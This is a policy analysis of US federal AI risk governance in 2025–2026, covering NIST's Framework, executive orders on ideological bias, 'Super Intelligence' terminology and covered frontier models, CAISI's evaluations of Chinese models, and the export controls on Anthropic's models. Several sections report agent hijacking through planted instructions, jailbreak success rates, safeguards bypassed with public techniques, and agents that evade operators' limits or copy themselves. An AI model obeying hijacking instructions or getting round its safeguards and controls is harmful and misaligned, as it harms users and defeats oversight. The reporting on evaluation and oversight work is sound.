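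The Plan justified the research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. This argument is about reliability, and the Plan doesn't discuss models that resist their operators. Still, a method that shows why a model chose a target could also show that a model is lying, so the research may be useful against misalignment.

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its tasks under the Plan, including maintaining national security evaluations, considering a formal guideline on detecting deepfakes, and testing Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. In NIST's task, the word means agreement with the party's positions, which NIST treats as a problem.

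### The unfinished revision of the Framework

NIST had not published a revised Framework by 4 December 2026, as far as the public record shows. In March its slides still listed the revision as a task. In June the Framework's main page had a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August the online edition described a revised version as "in progress". There is no sign of a new Generative AI Profile either.

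More than sixteen months had passed since the Plan. NIST took about as long to write the original Framework, so this would be a normal pace for a thorough rewrite but a slow one for deleting a few references. NIST may be making larger changes or may have put other work first, and it has not said which.

The Action Plan has so far changed what NIST intends to advise, but not the Framework itself. An organization that downloads it still gets the 2023 text, which covers diversity and environmental impact.

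### Ideological bias as a federal risk

On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models that agencies buy, and it sets two principles for them:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
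- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

As an example of the problem, Trump cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier failed to comply, the supplier pays for taking the system out of use.

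In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB explained how to apply the order. An agency buying a language model must get basic documentation from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. The supplier must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases, the agency can ask for more, such as the supplier's own bias tests or the hidden instructions that steer the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

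This approach relies on disclosure, probably its most workable part. An official can check whether a supplier has handed over its instructions to the model, but would struggle to prove that a model is neutral on abortion or taxes. A supplier can largely comply by disclosing the judgments it has built in.

NIST's Framework also treats bias as a risk, but a different kind of bias. If a hiring model learns from old records to rank women lower for engineering jobs, that is harmful bias under the Framework, even though nobody put an ideology into the model. The order's two principles do little to address it. If a developer instructs an image generator to vary the race of everyone it draws, including medieval English kings, the order covers this directly, while the Framework would treat it mostly as a problem of accuracy.

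In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register, Trump goes further by treating a rule against discrimination as a cause of bias. He objects that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results so that outcomes don't differ between groups.

Whether he is right depends on the accuracy of a lender's records, which a general rule about bias can't determine. If the records are accurate and two groups repay loans at different rates, equalizing the groups' scores would make the predictions worse. But if the records are skewed, for instance because the lender pursued late payments more aggressively in some neighborhoods, correcting for that would improve the predictions.

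### "Super intelligence" in place of AI

Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

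The administration says it is replacing the term "AI" because the term undersells the technology. The order's opening section describes today's frontier systems as doing far more than imitating or automating parts of human intelligence, and doesn't mention any risk. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," Trump said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week earlier, he told the United Nations that the word makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

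The order keeps the 2020 statutory definition, so its term "super intelligence" officially covers a bank's credit-scoring program. Outside government, the word has usually meant a system that far surpasses human thinking, and many researchers doubt that one exists yet. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), published six days before the order, reported a proposal in Congress that used this older meaning. Read literally, a ban on "super intelligence" as the order defines it would also cover spam filters.

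Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening section. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. No proposal had been reported by 4 December, so the adviser may have missed the deadline or submitted one privately.

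A definition that followed the opening section closely would describe frontier systems and leave out the credit-scoring program. If Congress also substituted it for "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, simpler software could fall outside statutes that cover it today. Congress could avoid this by keeping the old definition and adding the new one as a narrower category, which would give federal law its first statutory distinction between ordinary AI and the most capable models.

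On the day of the deadline, Trump asked for wider use of the term. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he claimed the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory. Such a requirement would go well beyond the order, which puts no obligations on private parties.

### Finding and comparing documents

Anyone researching federal AI policy now has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". The first term finds NIST's Framework, its Profile and OMB's memoranda, but can miss guidance from after September 2026. The second can miss those earlier documents, and it also brings up academic work and bills that use the term in its older sense.

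The order exempts historical documents but covers websites, which agencies edit in place. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI, dated June 2017 and last modified the day after the order. A catalog that copies the page's title and date would record that NIST had a super intelligence program in 2017. The menu on the same page still lists the Framework under its old name.

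The change involves a lot of work at NASA. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, by Space.com, describes a four-phase internal schedule that runs into December. "Generative AI" becomes "generative SI", and one update is "a breaking change" that NASA expects to disrupt existing software connections. Staff may still write "machine learning" and "large language model", but not "SI, formerly known as AI", which would help readers and search engines connect the two terms. Some NASA employees warned in an internal meeting that the change would confuse the public because the two terms already meant different things.

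State laws and industry standards still use "AI", and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from them and from companies' compliance programs. For now only the wording differs, so a company that sells to both California and the federal government can treat the terms as equivalent until Congress adopts a new definition.

The names of federal bodies have also become harder to follow. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST's consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May. In October, MeriTalk called it the "NIST AI Consortium" and ExecutiveGov the "NIST SI Consortium".

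### Which reading fits?

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" under Executive Order 14110, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. It was discussing the June 2026 order on covered frontier models, which fits that description. The order's stated policy is to harden information systems "against external threats" and protect intellectual property from adversaries (Federal Register, 2026).

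The contrast is a little too sharp for the Biden years, because President Biden's reporting duty was itself a security measure that rested on a defense law. It also needs updating for what came afterwards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the October guidance separates an "SI control incident", in which the AI is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. Actions that an adversary directed don't count as uninstructed, so the federal government now has a voluntary category that excludes them.

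In June 2025, the center's stated focus could fairly be summarized as misuse by adversaries alone. Federal policy as a whole now covers other risks too. The table compares the texts by subject.

| Subject | Under President Biden | Since January 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | In the order and the Profile | Focus of the testing center and the June 2026 order | Kept, with more emphasis |
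| Biological and chemical weapons | In the order and the Profile | In the center's focus and the Action Plan | Kept |
| AI evading control | In the order; mostly dropped from the Profile in July 2024 | Control research in the Plan; control incidents from October 2026 | Returned in another form |
| Unequal treatment of groups | In the order, the Framework, the Profile and OMB's rules | Unlawful discrimination still in OMB's rules; fairness gone from the consortium's terms | Narrowed |
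| Misinformation | A category in the Profile | The Plan orders references out of the Framework; deepfake work continues | Mostly lost as a priority |
| Environmental harm | In the Framework, the Profile and OMB's rules | Gone from OMB's high-impact definition; climate change to leave the Framework | Mostly lost as a priority |
| Ideological bias | No category | Conditions on language models that agencies buy | New |

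For weapons and hacking, the change from safety to security is roughly a change of name only, as the hazards in the texts are almost the same as in 2023. The documents have cut coverage of unequal treatment, misinformation and the environment, although many of these cuts have yet to reach NIST's published guidance.

For frontier models, the rescission of Executive Order 14110 probably mattered more than any change of vocabulary. In 2024 the Commerce Department could send companies a mandatory survey about their largest models. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed under the institute's old name, give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements don't provide for public transparency about the tests and don't cover every frontier company. Developers without an agreement can keep their test results on the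 same hazards private.

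## Which hazards the federal AI testing center measures

NIST's testing center kept testing models after the word "safety" was removed from its name. Its choice of which hazards to test for is also a way of classifying risks, although nobody published it as one. Testing for a hazard gives officials a figure they can compare between models and over time, and without such a figure it is hard to set a limit on the hazard.

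### What the institute had to test

President Biden set out the program in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he signed on 24 October 2024. He made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), as the center was then called, the government's main contact for companies willing to have their frontier models tested. It had 180 days to try to test at least two such models before release. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

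- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

The last item matters because a model that is mediocre at hacking might still be good at training a model that hacks better. AISI could add other risks to the list. Biden also wanted AISI to test for privacy, discrimination and other civil rights risks "as appropriate".

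Deception isn't among the four abilities, although Biden had used it as an example of a dangerous capability in Executive Order 14110 a year earlier. A test for malicious behavior might detect a deceptive model, but the memorandum doesn't define "malicious", and an agent could bypass its limits to finish an ordinary task without anyone intending harm.

Biden divided the work among several agencies, mostly according to who could handle the secrets involved.

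| Hazard | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | Energy Department, DHS and AISI to plan them |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Autonomous behavior | AISI | None assigned |

A good test question about warhead design may itself be secret. The Energy Department had 30 days after receiving a model to finish an initial evaluation. It had to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might reveal more of its abilities.

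The NSA had 120 days to become able to run quick classified cyber tests. Agencies had to share test results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, but the public would never see much of this work.

If AISI or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. AISI had no power to stop a release. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

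### The first published tests and NIST AI 800-1

AISI published its first two model evaluations jointly with the UK's AI Safety Institute, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so AISI had already chosen the main subjects of its testing by then.

Both evaluations covered cyber abilities, biology, and software and AI development. In the cyber part of the o1 evaluation, AISI gave models 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45 percent, and the best older model solved 35 percent. In the AI development part, an agent had to improve the quality or speed of a machine learning model, which is a fair first test of the last ability on Biden's list.

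The biology questions tested general research skills, such as interpreting DNA sequences. AISI used them in place of dangerous questions because a public test can't ask how to make a pathogen more lethal. A high score means a model would be useful in a biology laboratory, but doesn't by itself show that it would help somebody build a weapon.

The testers also found that they could routinely get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known techniques. That result applied to the version customers used, while the biology and cyber scores measured the model's underlying ability. A regulator needs both results, because the right response depends on the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards.

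AISI published a draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to anticipate who might misuse a model and how, measure that risk before release, protect the weights from theft, and watch for misuse after release. The second draft gives more attention to marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with other tools.

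NIST AI 800-1 covers only misuse, as its title indicates. It offers developers little help with the risk that an agent might copy itself to another company's servers, because no person would be misusing the agent.

Biden's instructions for the guidance were nearly as narrow. He asked for it to cover measuring biological, chemical and cyber risk, misuse to harass or impersonate people, and safeguards against malicious use, along with general advice on managing risk throughout a model's life. He included autonomous behavior among the things to test but not among the subjects for guidance.

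### The evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center the new task of evaluating frontier models from China. By July 2026 the center, now called CAISI, had published at least five such evaluations.

The first covered three models from DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some of its own. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two security tests produced larger gaps:

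- **Agent hijacking.** Testers planted malicious instructions to draw an AI agent away from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** Testers used a common technique for getting around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

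The announcement gives the first result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often hijacking works. The rates could be 1 percent for American agents and 12 percent for DeepSeek's, or 5 percent and 60 percent. A company deciding whether any agent is safe enough to read its email needs the actual rates.

The jailbreaking result matters most to businesses that put DeepSeek's models into their own products. It is less relevant to the risk from determined criminals, who can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

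The center also measured political content, price and popularity. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Price and popularity are not hazards, though popularity affects how many people a hazard can reach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the results that "American AI dominates", a comment about competition rather than safety.

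In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the CVE-Bench cyber tasks, it solved 50.5 percent, more than DeepSeek's V3.1 (36.7 percent) but less than OpenAI's GPT-5 (65.6 percent). On Cybench, another set of cyber tasks, it only matched V3.1 at 40 percent, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

The center also asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the September report on DeepSeek because the center used a larger set of questions for Kimi.

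### How the center calculated an eight-month gap

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, uses nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It has no section on security or censorship. Its main result is that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The center borrowed its method from school exams. It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that model i solves task j is

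p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success. If DeepSeek had an even chance on a task, Opus would succeed about 75 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times DeepSeek's, and it would have a 93 percent chance on the same task.

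This is a good way to compare models that took different tests. It is less useful as a measure of danger, because the center gave all five domains equal weight and only cyber is a hazard in itself. An average across domains also hides how much the gap between two models varies. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent on one competition to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. In cyber, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the tasks, while the center estimated from a subset that DeepSeek would solve 32 percent.

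The evaluation shows why independent tests are useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models released about two months earlier. On the center's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

### Safeguards and simulated attacks

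CAISI examined safeguards again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did, and they allowed it to help develop software exploits.

In July 2026 the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only cyber risks. They tested the model in a simulated company network where an attacker must complete a long series of steps, including tampering with the company's software supply chain and finally stealing data. TechInformed reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

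The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so these averages do not represent proportions of the work. The two institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and CAISI found the same when it tested the model's ability to write exploits.

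Someone had to tell Kimi K3 to attack, so the test measures what a criminal could do with the model, and only indirectly how much damage a model could do if it attacked without being told to. It does not measure how likely a model is to do that.

### DualChem

Chemical weapons had been on the list since 2024, but the first public benchmark on them came out on 28 October 2026. Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers, made it under a research agreement with the center (by then called CAISSI) announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

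The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, which experts wrote and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize. An honest chemist might ask DualChem's questions, but the answers could also help somebody make something dangerous.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. On average they answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Scale also found large differences between the models' and the experts' judgments of how serious each question's dual-use risk was.

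Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit than when it had low risk and high benefit. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said they did not see this pattern. Models mostly answered even questions they had recognized as potentially dual-use.

Answering is sometimes the right choice, because most people who ask about a chemical process have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to them. But if a model's refusals don't depend on how risky a request is, making it better at recognizing danger won't by itself make it safer. Developers would also have to train it to act on what it recognizes.

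Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift, meaning how much a novice gains from using a model. A score on 600 questions can't measure uplift directly, because that requires a comparison with people who don't have the model, as in the 2025 virology trial. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to evaluating uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

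The results are also Scale's account of its own product. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means outsiders can't judge the questions.

### Which hazards have a number

The table compares what Biden asked for in 2024 with what the center has made public since, including DualChem.

| Hazard | October 2024 memorandum | Tests published in late 2024 | Public results, 2025–2026 |
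|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in all five evaluations |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, through general biology | GLM-5.2's refusals only |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No | DualChem |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes, by the Energy Department | No | No |
| Autonomous malicious behavior | Yes | Not as a separate subject | Only when told to attack |
| Building other dangerous models | Yes | Partly, through AI development | No, only ordinary software engineering |
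| Discrimination and privacy | Where appropriate | No | No |
| Hijacked agents | Not named | No | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 |
| Chinese political narratives | Not named | No | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking |

Cyberattacks are by far the best-measured hazard. They are probably also the easiest to measure, because a program can check whether a model broke into a test machine without anyone getting hurt. No such check exists for a biological weapon. The amount of testing is therefore a poor guide to how worried officials are about each hazard.

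AISI was already working on agent hijacking before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Earlier that month, it published an experiment in which new attacks raised the success rate against an agent from 11 to 81 percent. Testing for political narratives was new, but the same Action Plan that led the center to measure the Chinese Communist Party's false claims also told NIST to remove misinformation from its Framework.

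The center's public results stopped covering AI development at a bad time, since AI companies now use models for much of their own research. Autonomous behavior never had a separate public test. The October 2026 guidance on agents that bypass their operators' limits draws on the center's experience running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov, but it recommends practices for companies and reports no test results.

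The CBRN list does not cover conventional attacks. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators obtained information for largely viable plans involving an explosive device or the power grid in a covert test of four popular chatbots, described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). The Action Plan lists explosives among the weapons that worry the White House, but none of the center's evaluations described here includes a test for them.

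### Tests without published results

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in the summer of 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the June order on covered frontier models, which involves classified benchmarks. The center continued to test models internally.

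The halt was partial, since the Kimi K3 assessment, co-authored by the UK institute, came out in July. But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST published its draft on uplift two weeks later, so the center could still issue advice on how to test.

There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers choose a model. The center avoided most of that problem in its evaluations of Chinese models by publishing scores without the methods, and it could do the same for American models. So far, American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison.

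Developers publish some test results, but these rarely mention the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. The UK institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Outsiders can't tell whether the center found flaws that the companies left out, or whether it has tested a given hazard in private or not at all.

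## The 2026 order on covered frontier models

The testing center had to stop publishing while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order brought back a federal category for models based on what they can do, which he had abolished on his first day in office. A model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" by its ability to hack.

### Why hacking brought the category back

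For more than sixteen months after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, no presidential order in force sorted models by how dangerous they were. In spring 2026 Anthropic produced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first gave it only to a group of partners "to secure the world's most critical software", according to the CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). The report also cites experts who say that Mythos can exploit flaws at an unprecedented pace. The government keeps its own measurements secret, so the public case for the order rests largely on what companies and outside testers have disclosed.

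A model like this helps whoever gets it first. A company that makes hospital software can repair flaws before anyone attacks them if it has the model a month before criminals have anything comparable, but criminals who get it first can break in before a repair exists. This is why the order is mostly about who gets early access and has little on whether a developer should release a model at all.

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft in which developers would voluntarily provide access up to 90 days before wider release. The final order shortened that period to 30 days.

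### How the order works

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models reach it, after consulting other officials, including the President's science adviser and CISA's director.
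2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although many summaries count them back from public release. A developer that planned to release a model to partner banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May would give the government access from 30 January, three months before the public. The cut from 90 days to 30 may therefore be smaller than it looks, depending on how long partners have the model before the public does.

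The order doesn't explain what happens if government testers find something alarming during the 30 days. It gives nobody the power to extend the review or block a release, and section 3(c) rules out reading the review provisions as authority for a mandatory license. It also doesn't specify whether the NSA should test a model with its safeguards switched on. Executive Order 14110 had settled that question by classifying models without regard to any safeguards the developer added.

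NIST, which runs the testing center, has only a consulting role, although President Biden had made the center the companies' main contact. The NSA was an obvious choice to judge hacking ability, but it has no similar background in biology.

The order treats covered models as both a hazard and a useful tool for cyber defense. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

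A separate provision gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer to take part. If three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that banks use, the program's makers could receive three reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget, and that a federal store of flaws and model details would attract attackers.

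### The unpublished framework

Agencies were supposed to put the arrangements for access and partners into a "voluntary framework". On 3 August a White House official said that it was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports the same confirmation without details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

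Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), writing for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites her own source. Mitchell (2026), writing for the Daily Signal in *SCOOP*, reports what officials told companies about open-weight models.

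| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Officials finished the framework by the deadline | Statement by a White House official |
| Developers can volunteer access for up to 30 days | Text of the order |
| A covered model must be closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" | Unnamed sources, in Axios and Nolan |
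| It does not restrict open models after their release | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Officials are considering whether to add open-weight models | Remarks to industry, in Mitchell |

If the leaks are accurate, the framework's test differs from the order's. The order uses cyber benchmarks, whereas the framework's phrase "national security risks" could also include biological weapons. The order also has no exemption for open models. The framework is unpublished and the phrase is undefined, so the evidence for any firm conclusion is weak.

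The exemption matters because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A review before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still withdraw. One argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would not take part anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But that argument doesn't cover American companies that publish weights. Nolan reports that some of them don't know whether they could submit a model, and worry that customers will prefer closed products that seem to have government approval.

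The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. As far as the public record shows, the White House had not released it by 4 December.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems. This is one of the few public federal statements about what the newest models can do in cybersecurity.

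A day later, officials met the companies that had signed the President's voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, or about 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These details don't include the threshold for a covered model.

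### The export-control order on Anthropic

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, and long before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used other means to force two frontier models off the market. One was Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. The other was Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only selected customers could use.

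At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone.

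| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a license for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 18 June | Four members of the House ask Commerce for its legal basis and evidence |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China.

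The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, regulates military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

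Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who asks a question gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and Commerce has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers to millions of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar arguments against the order.

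The government gave few details about the risk. The letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Gold reports that the government had heard about it from a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, and that the jailbreak supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

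Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak was poor evidence for shutting down the models. But Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, and Commerce has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with the company's.

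Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the testing center did such assessments, and confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary export license application gets.

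In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members, two from each party, had asked for the missing rules. They wanted to know whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

Commerce ended the episode through an agreement with Anthropic. According to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The order was aimed at two models, but the commitment also covers future ones. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's earlier letter of 26 June,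 which allowed access by "certain trusted partners", nearly the same phrase as in the June executive order.

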